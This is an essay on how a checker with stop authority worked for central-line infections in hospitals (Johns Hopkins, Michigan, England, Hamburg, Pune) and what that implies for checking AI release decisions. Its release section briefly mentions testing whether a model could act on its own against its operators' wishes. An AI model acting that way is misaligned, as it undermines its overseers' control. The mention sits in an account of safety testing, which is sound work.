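# Checklists enforced by an independent checker: the central-line protocol and AI release decisions

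## Checklists, checkers and how an AI release is decided

A safety checklist is a short written list of steps that people must complete before or during risky work. In 2001 Peter Pronovost, a critical-care specialist at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, wrote one for doctors who insert central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein near the heart. He and his team then persuaded the hospital's administrators to let nurses stop any doctor who skipped a step. Infections from the lines fell almost to zero. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande (2007) made the case famous in an article for *The New Yorker*.

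Companies that build advanced AI models have safety steps to complete before a release. They could give an employee the job of confirming each step and the authority to halt the work, as the central-line protocol does with nurses. That employee would be in a harder position than the nurse. A nurse who stops a doctor delays one procedure by a few minutes, and the hospital that employs them both wants the step done. An employee who stops a product launch delays something the employer wants, perhaps for months and at great cost. Whether the arrangement can work for AI releases depends on why it worked in hospitals and how much of that still applies when checkers have to stop their own employer.

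### Central lines and the five precautions

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) distinguishes a central line from an ordinary drip, which is a short tube in a hand or arm. A central line usually enters a large vein in the neck, chest or groin, reaches close to the heart, and can stay in place for weeks or months. Doctors use it to give drugs, fluids or nutrition and to carry out certain tests. The lines are common in intensive care.

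The line also opens a path through the skin into the bloodstream. According to CDC's *Background Information* (2011), lines in place for only a short time are most often infected by organisms from the patient's own skin, which migrate from the insertion site along the outside of the tube and settle on its tip. Hands, fluids and equipment can also directly contaminate the tube or its hub, the connector outside the body where staff attach syringes and tubing. *Educational interventions alone and combined with port protector*, a study of a respiratory care unit, reports that bacteria mostly travel along the outside of the line in its first week and more often through the inside after that. An insertion checklist therefore acts mainly on early infections. Infections in the third week depend more on how staff handle the line each day.

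Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, concentrated on five precautions from CDC's recommendations. They picked the ones with the greatest effect on infection and the fewest obstacles to adoption:

1. Wash the hands.
2. Use full barriers during the insertion: a cap, mask, sterile gown and sterile gloves for the doctor, and a sterile drape over the patient.
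3. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic.
4. Avoid the femoral vein, in the groin, if possible.
5. Remove lines that the patient does not need.

Other sources list the five steps differently. Gawande leaves out avoiding the groin and removing unneeded lines, counts the drape and the doctor's clothing as separate steps, and adds a sterile dressing over the site. *APSIC revised guidelines for prevention of central line associated bloodstream infections (CLABSI)* (Ling, Apisarnthanarak and colleagues, 2026) also includes a dressing, along with the choice of site, and moves the daily review of whether the patient needs the line to a separate maintenance list. Every version includes hand washing, barriers and chlorhexidine.

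The items that are only sometimes included are mostly harder to check. Whether the doctor put on a mask and whether the drape covers the patient's legs are observable items, which any trained onlooker can mark as done or not done. Whether a patient still needs the line is a judgement item, meaning that the checker has to decide whether something is good enough or necessary enough, and informed people can disagree. The choice of vein is partly observable and partly a matter of judgement, since an onlooker can see that the doctor is using the groin but may not know whether another site was possible.

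The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which distributes the Johns Hopkins materials to other hospitals, treats the two kinds of item differently. AHRQ's *Guide* recommends that nurses stop an insertion when they see a breach of the precautions. But it recommends only that staff ask the doctors every day whether the patient needs the line, a decision AHRQ calls complex and hard to standardise.

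Here, a line infection means a bloodstream infection caused by a central line. Hospitals measure these infections relative to the time patients spend with a central line. One patient with a central line for one day counts as one catheter-day, even if the patient has two lines. A unit that always has ten patients with central lines accumulates 300 catheter-days in a 30-day month. If one of them develops a line infection, the rate for that month is 1 ÷ 300 × 1,000, or about 3.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days.

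### Reading, confirming and who holds the list

In his later book, *The Checklist Manifesto*, Gawande describes two kinds of checklist that he learned about from Boorman, a checklist designer at Boeing. People follow a READ-DO list like a recipe, reading each item, doing it and ticking it off before going on to the next. With a DO-CONFIRM list, they work from memory and experience, then pause and check the list to make sure they left nothing out. READ-DO lists suit emergencies and procedures in which the order of steps is critical. According to the book, DO-CONFIRM lists leave skilled people more freedom in how they work.

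A pilot alone in a small aircraft checks their own work against the list, but at Johns Hopkins somebody else does the checking. AHRQ's *Central Line Insertion Care Team Checklist*, which comes from the hospital, assigns the form to an assistant, who may be a nurse, a technician or another doctor. The checklist has grown to twenty steps, some unrelated to infection, such as obtaining the patient's consent and confirming the position of the tube by X-ray.

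The form is a confirming checklist, with questions about what the operator did. But twelve of the twenty questions come before the procedure starts, when a correction takes only a minute or two. If staff reached a confirming list only after the needle had gone in, they could record a missed hand wash but do little else about it. The form also has a column headed "Yes with reminder" for steps that the doctor completed only after the assistant spoke up. Over many insertions, the unit can use that column to count how often it needed the assistant.

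The US expert guidance *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* (Buetti, Marschall and colleagues, 2022) still advises that if a hospital uses a checklist, someone other than the person inserting the line should fill it in. It recommends that a trained observer watch the insertion and have the power to stop it.

### The checker's powers

The decision-maker is the person or body that decides whether the procedure or the release goes ahead. The checker confirms that each step was done, and is someone who neither did the step nor made that decision. At the bedside, the doctor usually does the steps and makes the decision, which is one reason to have a nurse hold the checklist.

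Stop authority is a checker's recognised right to halt the work until someone corrects a skipped step. Nurses had ways of correcting doctors long before 2001. Gawande describes these as ranging from a gentle question about a forgotten mask to a nurse physically blocking him when she thought he had used too few drapes. Without a recognised right to stop a doctor, though, many nurses were unsure whether it was their place to do so, or whether a particular step was worth a confrontation. The new rule settled both questions in advance and gave nurses the administration's backing.

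Hospitals limit the right only in emergencies, which AHRQ exempts because a patient may die while the doctor looks for a gown. After an emergency insertion, Ling and colleagues still recommend that staff replace the line within 48 hours if they could not ensure sterile technique.

Escalation means taking a disputed stop to someone senior to the person who was stopped. Johns Hopkins told its nurses to page the unit director, at any time, if a doctor would not correct a violation. This only works if the director backs the nurse. AHRQ's *Appendix 9* lists twelve conditions that go with large reductions in infection, including a policy that clinical leaders enforce and senior doctors visibly support.

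An override is a decision by someone senior to go ahead despite the checker's stop. A check can still work if overrides are allowed, provided they are rare and recorded. The Johns Hopkins form requires a report of any deviation that the doctor did not correct. A doctor who carries on over the nurse's objection has not used an override, because nobody senior has decided to go ahead.

### Forgetting, cutting corners and wishful reasoning

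Debiasing is any method that makes a person's judgement or conduct less prone to a predictable error. Methods include training, changes in incentives, second opinions and checklists. Which is likely to help depends on why the person made the error, and people can miss a step for at least three reasons.

In October 1935 a new Boeing bomber crashed on a test flight, killing two of its five crew, because the pilot had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. He was the US Army Air Corps' chief of flight testing, so more training seemed unlikely to help, and a group of test pilots wrote a checklist instead. A list in the pilot's own hands can be enough for this kind of failure, because a pilot who has forgotten the lock would welcome the reminder. Much the same holds for people who never learned that a step matters, because a list at least puts the expected minimum in writing. AHRQ considers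 this lack of knowledge the biggest barrier to good practice with central lines.

People also cut corners under pressure. A doctor may know that the patient needs a full-length drape but skip it because the drapes are in a store room down the corridor. A reminder would not help that doctor, but making the step easier would, and AHRQ recommends a cart that holds all the equipment in one place. A nurse who will not let the insertion begin without the drape may also help, since skipping the step then no longer saves time.

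The remaining failure is motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the answer they want. The evidence seems sufficient to them, or the rule does not seem to fit the case. A checklist that they fill in themselves offers little protection, because they will sincerely believe that the box should be ticked.

One incident shows how hard these failures can be to tell apart. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, retells Gawande's account of an operation in Amman at which the surgeon touched a lamp without noticing and contaminated his glove. When the nurse told him to change it, he said it was fine, and she made him change it anyway. He may have believed what he said, or he may just have wanted to continue operating. The nurse didn't need to know which, because the glove was contaminated either way.

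Only observable items offer that convenience. When an item calls for judgement, the checker has to assess the reasoning and can get it wrong. A checker who hopes for the same outcome as the decision-maker may also drift to the same answer without any pressure from superiors.

### From training to release

An AI release decision is the decision to make a model available outside the team that built it, whether to the developer's other staff, selected customers or the public. One model can go through several such decisions. Practice varies between companies, but the stages are broadly similar and often overlap.

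Engineers first train a model on a very large body of text, computer code and other data, and then train it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse certain requests. This produces a series of versions, and the one that goes on sale may be newer than the one the testers examined. "The tests covered the final version" is therefore a sensible item for a checklist, because a checker can observe whether it was done and a busy team could easily forget it.

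Testers then look for dangerous abilities. They may test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, or whether it could act on its own in ways its operators do not want. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what must be in place before they release a model. These policies often set thresholds of ability and require stronger precautions above each one.

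A checker can confirm that the tests took place, on which version and when. It is harder to confirm what the results mean. A model that fails a task might succeed with better instructions, more time or better tools, so a failure is good evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed. Whether they did is a judgement item, which leaves room for wishful reasoning when a launch date is near.

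Safeguards are measures to stop people from misusing the model or the model from doing harm by itself. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, limiting access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. Developers usually ask specialists to try to break these defences. Anyone with access to the system can see that a filter is switched on, but people can disagree about how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

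The results then go to review. Safety staff write up what they found, other employees question it, and outside experts sometimes take part. An independent checker would fit most naturally at this stage. Under the definition above, the people who ran a test cannot be its independent checkers, even if they are safety staff.

The chief executive or a small group of senior managers usually decides whether to release a model. They weigh the review against the launch date, the competition, customers' demands and the money already spent. They can approve the release, refuse it, delay it, limit it to a few customers at first, or ask for another safeguard. A developer can later withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although it cannot undo the harm that users have already done with it. If it has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back.

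The board of directors typically appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. A board may have a formal say in a release or may only receive reports, but either way it relies heavily on what management chooses to tell it. A nurse at Johns Hopkins could page a director who outranked the doctor and had no stake in skipping the step. Within the company, a safety reviewer in dispute with the chief executive can appeal only to the board.

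## Before-and-after studies of central-line infections

The Johns Hopkins evidence comes from a before-and-after study, in which researchers measure the infection rate in a hospital unit, change how the unit works, and measure the rate again. Hospitals still use this design because it is inexpensive and no patient has to go without the new precautions. Deng, Yue and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reducing Central Line‐Associated Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* to evaluate a nurse-led routine for looking after lines in five intensive care units. The design's weakness is that anything else that changes between the two measurements can also affect the rate. At Johns Hopkins, the first and last measurements were almost five years apart, and nurses had stop authority for only the final 13 months.

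### Five measures in one unit

Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues (2004), in *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit*, followed two units at the hospital from January 1998 to December 2002. The surgical unit had 16 beds for patients recovering from general, orthopaedic, transplant, trauma or vascular surgery. The control unit had 15 beds for heart-surgery patients. The surgical unit adopted five measures over almost three years, while the control unit adopted only one of them, education.

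| Start | Measure | Control unit |
|---|---|---|
| February 1999 | Education on preventing line infections, with a hospital policy on central lines | Yes |
| June 1999 | A cart holding all the equipment for an insertion | No |
| June 2001 | A daily question on ward rounds: can any lines come out? | No |
| November 2001 | A checklist that the bedside nurse fills in | No |
| December 2001 | Stop authority for nurses | No |

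Infection-control staff gave 16 lectures for nurses and five for doctors. From October 2000, anyone who wanted to insert a line first had to take an online course and pass a ten-question test. Doctors in the surgical unit had been collecting supplies for a sterile insertion from eight different places, and when they were busy they often left something out. The cart kept these supplies together, and a support worker restocked it every four hours.

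### What the nurses saw and did

For two weeks in November 2001, nurses filled in the checklist for 26 procedures without telling the doctors. Only eight were new insertions. In the other 18, the doctor replaced an existing line over a guide wire, which stays in the vein while the old tube comes out and the new one goes in.

Doctors followed every step in 16 of the 26 procedures, or 62%. They always cleaned the patient's skin, wore sterile gloves and put on a sterile dressing. They failed to drape the patient properly four times, and left off the hat, mask or gown twice. They missed hand cleaning most often, skipping it in all ten of the procedures in which they missed any step. These were experienced staff and trainees who had already passed a test on the subject, and the step they missed most was observable and undisputed.

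In December the unit's leaders told the residents, who are qualified doctors still training in a specialty, about the checklist. They also authorized the nurses to stop a procedure, except in an emergency. In a dispute, the nurse was to page the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. Pronovost told Today's Hospitalist, in *How a simple checklist changed one hospital's approach to bloodstream infections* (2004), that nurses could page him personally and that the rule had never led to a controversy.

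Nurses completed 38 checklists in the first month and had to intervene in 12 of the procedures (32%). To limit paperwork, Berenholtz and colleagues did not collect details of the violations. They also do not report how many of the 12 interventions stopped the procedure and how many were reminders.

In a rough comparison of the two sets of forms, doctors fell short in 38% of procedures when they did not know that nurses were observing them and in 32% when they did, which is hardly a difference with so few procedures. Violations later settled at 15 to 25%, which the researchers attributed to new residents rotating through the unit. Nurses were completing 20 to 30 checklists every two weeks, so this amounts to no more than four violations a week, although Today's Hospitalist reports about eight reminders a week. On either figure, the nurses were still finding lapses long after everyone knew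 the rule. They seem to have corrected individual mistakes without stopping doctors from making them, so a unit that relied on this would need its checkers permanently.

Most of the doctors the nurses checked were also residents, who were junior, temporary and answerable to the attending physician whom the nurse could page. The unit's co-directors sat on the team that had designed the programme, so a nurse who stopped a resident was enforcing the wishes of the resident's own superiors. In an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be a safety employee who halts a junior engineer's work with the chief executive's support. The study contains no evidence about nurses stopping attending physicians against the hospital's wishes.

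The unit's nurses also could not check the lines that anaesthetists routinely inserted in the operating theatre before patients arrived in the unit. Berenholtz and colleagues counted infections from those lines too, but did not record where each line had been inserted.

### How far infections had fallen by December 2001

The surgical unit's rate of line infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter of 1998 to zero in the last quarter of 2002. The control unit's rate fell from 5.7 to 1.6 over the same period, which also looks like a large improvement.

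Rates from single quarters can be misleading, however. The control unit averaged 9.6 infections per 1,000 catheter-days over the five years (167 infections in 17,383 catheter-days), but its first and last quarters were both well below that. Each of those quarters had only a handful of infections, so one or two more or fewer would have changed the rate noticeably. The surgical unit averaged 6.3 per 1,000 (126 infections in 19,905 catheter-days), so its starting rate of 11.3 was well above its average.

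Berenholtz and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to all 20 quarters for each unit, allowing one bend in the first quarter of 1999, when the education began. After the bend, the logarithm of the surgical unit's rate fell by 0.12 a quarter, which means the rate itself fell by about 11% a quarter. The control unit's slope was −0.013, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

The same slope can be used to estimate how much improvement came before stop authority. The last quarter of 2001 is 11 quarters after the bend, and e<sup>−0.12 × 11</sup> is about 0.27, so the fitted rate had already fallen by about 73% when nurses gained the right to stop a procedure. Starting from 11.3, that would leave about 3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. By the end of 2002, after a year of stop authority, the fitted rate had fallen by about 83% in total.

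This estimate needs some caution, because a curve with only one bend has to decline steadily after it. It would show a gradual fall even if the real rate had stayed level until December 2001 and then dropped sharply. The five-year totals provide a rough check. If the catheter-days were spread evenly, about 15,900 of them were in the four years before 2002. Even if all 126 infections happened in those years, the rate would have averaged only 7.9, so it cannot have stayed at 11.3 until the nurses began to intervene. Either the rate had already fallen, or the first quarter of 1998 was unusually bad.

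A unit whose infection rate starts unusually high through bad luck will tend to look better later whatever it does, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. The surgical unit's starting rate was more than double the average of 5.3 that Berenholtz and colleagues assume for American intensive care units.

The gap between the two slopes is better evidence than the fall from 11.3 to zero, because both units belonged to the same hospital and got the same education. It suggests that at least one of the surgical unit's other four measures worked. But the cart was the only one of the four in place from June 1999 to June 2001, and on the fitted curve the infection rate had fallen by about two-thirds by mid-2001. If the curve is roughly right, the cart is a more likely cause of the early improvement than the nurses are. The comparison between units is imperfect, because heart-surgery patients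 differ from other surgical patients and the researchers did not measure how ill either group was.

The improvement lasted. From January 2003 to April 2004 the surgical unit had two line infections, or 0.54 per 1,000 catheter-days. The control unit later adopted the other measures, and Berenholtz and colleagues describe its results as similar.

### Gawande's "eleven per cent"

Gawande writes that the ten-day line-infection rate at Johns Hopkins went from eleven per cent to zero. He converted a rate of 11.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days into a risk for one patient. The risk on any one day is 0.0113, so the risk over ten days is roughly ten times that, or 11.3%. More precisely, the chance of avoiding infection for ten days in a row is (1 − 0.0113)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.893, which leaves a risk of 10.7% and also rounds to eleven. Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every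 day.

The arithmetic is sound, and the result is easier to picture than a rate per 1,000 catheter-days, but Gawande describes a fall that took nearly five years as if it took one. In his account, Pronovost devised the checklist in 2001, the nurses gained their new authority a month after they began observing, and the team then monitored results for a year, during which the rate fell from eleven per cent to zero. The zero does come from the end of that year, but the eleven per cent comes from the first quarter of 1998, almost four years before the checklist and before any of the five measures began.

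His account of Johns Hopkins also leaves out two of the causes, the cart and the education, as well as the control unit. He mentions the daily question about removing lines but dates it to the same month as stop authority, although the unit had been asking it since June.

Gawande then credits the checklist with preventing 43 infections and eight deaths and saving two million dollars. Berenholtz and colleagues give those figures as yearly estimates for all five measures together. Only the 43 comes from the unit's own infection rate. They multiplied it by 18%, a published average for the share of patients who die of a line infection, to get eight deaths, with a range from 0 to 15, and by $45,254, the average extra cost of an infection, to get $1.9 million. The estimate of 43 is also high. The unit had about 4,000 catheter-days a year, so it could have prevented 43 infections a year only if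 the rate would otherwise have stayed near 11 per 1,000, but it averaged about 25 infections a year over the five years.

Gawande's account and two others made the checklist seem to work faster and better than the data show. Three years before Gawande, Today's Hospitalist reported that infections had nearly disappeared "almost overnight". It also reported that doctors followed the precautions in only 31% of new insertions and 69% of exchanges, but those percentages are the shares of the 26 observed procedures that were new insertions and exchanges, not compliance rates. Later, Harvard Magazine's *A checklist for surgical safety* (2009) placed the two infections of 2003 and 2004 in the 15 months immediately after the checklist began.

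### The Michigan project

One unit in a famous hospital, with Pronovost himself on call, could easily be a special case. Pronovost and colleagues tested the programme on a much larger scale in the Michigan project. They recruited 108 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, and 103 of them reported data, covering 375,757 catheter-days. Mostly during 2004, the units adopted the Johns Hopkins measures, including the authority to stop a procedure except in an emergency. Staff also received infection counts each month and infection rates each quarter. At the same time, each unit introduced a general programme to improve its safety culture, a daily goals sheet and separate measures against pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

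The median infection rate across units fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months and stayed there for the rest of the 18 months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4. After adjusting for hospital size and type, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the rate was 38% below its starting level in the first three months and 66% below after 16 to 18 months. Gawande reports the 66% reduction as happening in the first three months.

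A median of zero means only that at least half the units had no infections in a given quarter, which is common in small units even when the risk is real. By 16 to 18 months, the median unit had 367 catheter-days in a quarter. At an underlying rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, a unit of that size would average about half an infection per quarter and would have none in about 60% of quarters.

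The starting mean of 7.7 exaggerates in the other direction. A follow-up paper, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010), gives its standard deviation, a measure of spread, as 28.9, so a few units must have had very high rates. A unit with few catheter-days can have such a rate because one infection in 50 catheter-days is 20 per 1,000. Before the project, the participating units reported 695 infections a year in somewhat more than 200,000 catheter-days. That is roughly 3 per 1,000, much closer to the median than to the mean.

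Of the 103 units, 48 had no baseline data because 40 had started the programme immediately and eight did not report. This could have distorted the comparison, so Pronovost and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 53 units that reported throughout. The fall at 16 to 18 months was larger, at 85%, so the missing data are unlikely to have created the result.

Pronovost and colleagues could not randomise, because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. As evidence that the programme caused the fall in infections, they point out that units started at different times, that rates kept falling the longer the programme ran, and that no similar fall occurred outside Michigan. These points are reasonable and make chance or a seasonal swing a poor explanation. But they support the programme as a whole, and Pronovost and colleagues did not evaluate its parts separately.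 They also lacked the money to observe insertions, so nobody knows how often Michigan nurses stopped doctors, or whether nurses in some units ever did.

At least one other change, a wider supply of the antiseptic chlorhexidine, could have reduced infections without any nurse intervening. A nurse who may stop a doctor for using the wrong antiseptic can do little if the hospital hasn't bought the right one. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their kits for inserting central lines. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 46 of the hospitals had it in their intensive care units. Gawande describes senior executives who visited the units every month, found that the antiseptic and full-size drapes were missing, and obtained both.

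Hospital infection-control staff counted the infections independently of the doctors and nurses who were trying to reduce them, but both groups worked for the same hospitals. Counting also required some judgement, because someone had to decide whether bacteria in a patient's blood came from the line or from an infection elsewhere in the body. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan, an insurer, paid hospitals for submitting their data in the first year and for keeping infection rates low in later years. A hospital could therefore earn the later payments by underreporting infections as well as by preventing them. There is no evidence that staff biased their counts downward, and the fall was so large that such bias is unlikely to explain most of it.

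The gains lasted. In the 2010 follow-up of 90 of the original units, the median infection rate was zero and the mean was 1.1 after 34 to 36 months. The other 13 units had left because they did not want to pay the state hospital association's fee for further projects, and their infection rates had been no worse than those of the units that stayed. *Sustaining Reductions in Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections in Michigan Intensive Care Units* (Pronovost, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the yearly mean fell from 2.5 in 2004 to 0.76 in 2013, so a short burst of enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the gains. During the follow-up, nearly all the units said informally that they were keeping up the programme, but again nobody checked at the bedside.

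### Separating stop authority from the rest

At Johns Hopkins, the checklist was in use without stop authority for only a few weeks, and for two of those weeks the doctors did not know about it. Michigan introduced the checklist and stop authority together. Before-and-after data from these units therefore cannot show what the checklist would have achieved if nurses could only watch and record. Berenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that some measures may have mattered more than others and that the unit might not have needed all five. Studies with comparison groups account better for background trends, but they would need to vary stop authority alone to measure its effect.

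Sara Cosgrove, the hospital's epidemiologist, argues in Relias Media's *'Zero' heroes are those that speak up for safety* that the policy on its own did not reduce infections enough and that the most critical part was giving staff the power to speak up. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009), which Pronovost co-wrote, is more cautious. It describes the Michigan project as a complex cultural and organisational change, in which teams used hospital administrators to obtain resources and shift power, made cooperation good for people's reputations, and fed results back to staff. The two accounts are compatible, since stop authority is one way power shifted. Both come from insiders, who saw things that the infection counts leave out but also had a stake in the programme after years of work on it.

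Smaller before-and-after studies have had mixed results. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* describes a unit that went from four infections in 2009 to none in 2011 after training alone, then had one in each of the next three years. So a unit that starts with only four infections can reach zero, at least for a year, without giving anyone the authority to stop an insertion. In *The Impact of Bedside Behavior on Catheter-Related Bacteremia* (2004), researchers watched insertions 18 months after an education programme, found that staff were following good practice only modestly well, and corrected every deficiency they found. Infections went from 3.4 to 2.8 per 1,000 catheter-days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Improving bedside practice may help little when a unit's infection rate is already low.

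A study from Toledo, Ohio, comes closest to separating the effect of supervision from the effect of having a rule. In 2003 a surgical unit there required full sterile barriers for every insertion, but no senior doctor supervised. Intensive care specialists later began supervising the residents, and Papadimos, Hensely and colleagues (2008), in *Intensivist supervision of resident-placed central venous catheters*, conclude that this supervision was important in getting people to use the barriers. That fits the Johns Hopkins finding that trained doctors still skip steps. But the Toledo supervisors outranked the residents, so the study can't show whether a subordinate would have had the same effect.

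The nurses' own forms are the most direct evidence about stop authority. In 12 of the first 38 procedures, a nurse saw a violation and acted on it, and nurses kept finding violations for as long as anyone counted them. It is uncertain how many infections those interventions prevented, but the fitted curve gives a rough ceiling. A rate of 3 per 1,000 at the end of 2001 would mean about 12 infections a year in the surgical unit, and the checklist and stop authority together could hardly have prevented more than that, which is far below 43. At the 18% death rate that Berenholtz and colleagues used, preventing 12 infections would still save about two lives a year in a 16-bed unit, and the form takes a nurse less than two minutes to fill in.

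## Hospital studies with comparison groups

Central-line infections were already becoming less common in many hospitals during the 2000s, so some units that adopted the Johns Hopkins programme would have improved without it. Researchers can estimate the size of that improvement by tracking similar units that have not started the programme yet. Ideally, they choose at random which units wait, because otherwise the most motivated hospitals tend to start first.

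### The randomised trial

*A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line–associated bloodstream infections* (Marsteller, Sexton and Hsu, 2012) tested the Michigan package in 45 intensive care units at 35 hospitals. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning that researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals rather than individual patients. This design suits the programme because staff who have learned a new routine can't be expected to set it aside when they treat control patients. One group of hospitals started in March 2007 and the other in October 2007, so the later group served as the control for about seven months.

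| Period | Started March 2007 | Started October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 (before the programme) | 4.48 | 2.71 |
| October to December 2007 | 1.33 | 2.16 |
| End of the study, September 2008 | Below 1 | Below 1 |

By the end of 2007, the rate of line infections had fallen by 70% in the early group and by 20% in the control group. If the early group had improved only as much as the controls, its rate would have been about 3.6 infections per 1,000 catheter-days instead of 1.33. After statistical adjustment, Marsteller and colleagues estimated that the early group's rate was 81% below the controls' (95% confidence interval 43% to 94%).

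The early group happened to start with the higher rate, which gave it more room to improve and made some regression to the mean likely. But the control hospitals began the programme at the start of the quarter used for the comparison, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. They then cut their own rate to below 1 within a year. Each group improved after its own starting date, which is good evidence that the package caused much of the reduction.

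The trial can't say which part of the package was responsible, because both groups received all of it.

### England's waiting units

From 2009 to 2011 a government agency in England ran a similar programme called Matching Michigan. Almost all of the country's intensive care units joined, in four groups at different times. In adult units the average rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first quarter to 1.48 in the last. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that this nearly equals the 1.4 reached in Michigan. In a simple before-and-after study, the programme would have counted as a success.

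The staggered start makes that conclusion doubtful. Units still waiting to join improved as fast as those that had joined, so each new group started at about the infection rate the previous group had reached after its training. The decline did not speed up after a group's training day. Infections that patients picked up before intensive care also fell in parallel, although the programme did not target them.

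English hospitals had several other reasons to improve. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, the precautions had been national policy since 2007, and the government had been pressing hospitals to reduce infections for years. *Explaining Matching Michigan* also reports that staff widely used the precautions in two units that never joined. The waiting units could read the programme's materials online, and some may have started early. If so, the general trend includes part of the programme's effect. The English data therefore show no clear added benefit from joining, but they do not show that the programme had no effect.

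The infection counts may also be inaccurate. Among 17 units that let reviewers check their records, blood cultures ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. A later surveillance paper, *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections.

The results of the trial and the English programme are compatible if the package helps most where the precautions are not yet routine. But a high infection rate does not guarantee that the package will work. *Multistate programme to reduce catheter-associated infections in intensive care units with elevated infection rates* (Meddings, Greene and colleagues, 2020) found no statistically significant reduction in line infections in the first two of six planned groups of American units.

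The English programme provides little evidence about checkers. Its organisers did not ask units to report whether doctors followed the precautions, because they could not ensure that the answers were reliable. The infection rates could have fallen whether nurses stopped doctors in most units or in hardly any.

### A nurse who only records

*Efficacy of introducing a checklist to reduce central venous line associated bloodstream infections* (Wichmann, Belmar Campos and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to testing a checklist by itself. It covers 4,416 insertions over one year in the intensive care wards of a university hospital in Hamburg. All the staff were trained in the same five precautions, and for 1,518 of the insertions a nurse also filled in a checklist. The paper does not describe the nurse as having authority to stop the doctor.

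With the checklist there were 39 infections in 11,540 catheter-days, or 3.4 per 1,000. Without it there were 127 in 21,349, or 5.9 per 1,000. (Wichmann and colleagues print the first rate as 3.8, but 3.4 is what their counts give, and it also fits their rate ratio of 0.57.)

This result may not mean that a nurse who only records can prevent four infections in ten, because each team of doctor and nurse decided for itself whether to use the list. Careful teams may have used it more often, and their patients would probably have had fewer infections anyway. On 267 of the checklists the nurse left at least one section unfinished, and at least one nurse evidently filled in the form after the procedure. Infections were just as rare with the incomplete forms as with the complete ones, which adds to the doubt about the list's effect.

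Wichmann and colleagues suggest that knowing about the checklist may make a team concentrate, even if nobody consults it during the insertion. That is possible, but differences between the teams seem at least as likely an explanation. The control teams knew about the checklist too, and a form that a nurse completes afterwards cannot have prompted the doctor to put on a mask.

### Stop authority in Pune

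Johnson, Latif and colleagues (2022) brought Michigan's safety-culture programme to four neonatal intensive care units in Pune, India, and reported the results in *Implementation of the Comprehensive Unit-Based Safety Program to Improve Infection Prevention and Control Practices*. All four units authorised nurses and other staff to stop a procedure if someone skipped a step in sterile technique. Staff cleaned their hands on 51% of the occasions when they should have in the first month and on 73% fifteen months later. But bloodstream infections went from 5.99 to 6.40 per 1,000 patient-days. In the researchers' statistical model, the ratio of infection rates between the two periods was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.03), so there was no detectable change.

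This is only weak evidence against stop authority. The study had no comparison units, and the researchers counted all bloodstream infections that babies acquired in hospital, whether or not a central line caused them. The insertion checklist was introduced about seven months into the 16-month follow-up. One unit's infection rate halved, while another's rose from 8.9 to 15.4, largely because of an outbreak.

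The staff surveys may be more informative. Four hospitals gave nurses the authority to challenge doctors, but scores for communication openness fell in all four units, by about 11 percentage points on average. These scores cover how freely staff speak up and question people with more authority. The fall was statistically clear in only one unit, and Johnson and colleagues write that they saw nurses become more confident about speaking up in front of leaders. Perhaps being told to challenge doctors made nurses more aware of how hard it was.

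### Has anyone tested stop authority alone?

A bundle is a set of precautions that a hospital introduces together. Reviews of bundles generally report large benefits. *Prevention of Catheter-Related Infections and Complications*, a 2025 review, cites a pooled analysis of 59 studies in which line infections fell by 56%. In the studies that monitored whether staff complied, they fell by 61%. The difference is small, and it is between different sets of hospitals whose results varied widely. Monitoring may also mean only counting lapses.

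Schmid, Geffers and colleagues (2018), in *Preventive bundles to reduce catheter-associated bloodstream infections in neonatal intensive care*, reviewed 27 studies, none of which was a randomised trial of a bundle. In eight pooled studies, a baby's risk of a line infection was 42% lower with the bundle (relative risk 0.58). Seven studies that reported infection rates showed a similar reduction of 45%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the pattern of results in both sets suggests that studies with disappointing findings were less likely to be published.

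Assisting staff could stop an insertion in only five of the 27 studies. Schmid and colleagues do not compare those five with the rest, but their list of studies that found a statistically significant fall in infections includes only one of the five, compared with 16 of the other 22. Two more of the five reported reductions of 25% and 71%, and four of the five were large collaborations between hospitals. The comparison is therefore very rough, but it gives no sign that bundles with stop authority worked better than bundles without it.

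Schmid and colleagues conclude that studies of bundles are not suited to showing the benefit of individual components. Devrim, Ergun and colleagues had the same problem in a children's surgical unit, described in *The impact of a bundle for the prevention of central venous catheter-associated bloodstream infections*. They had introduced every element at once, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately.

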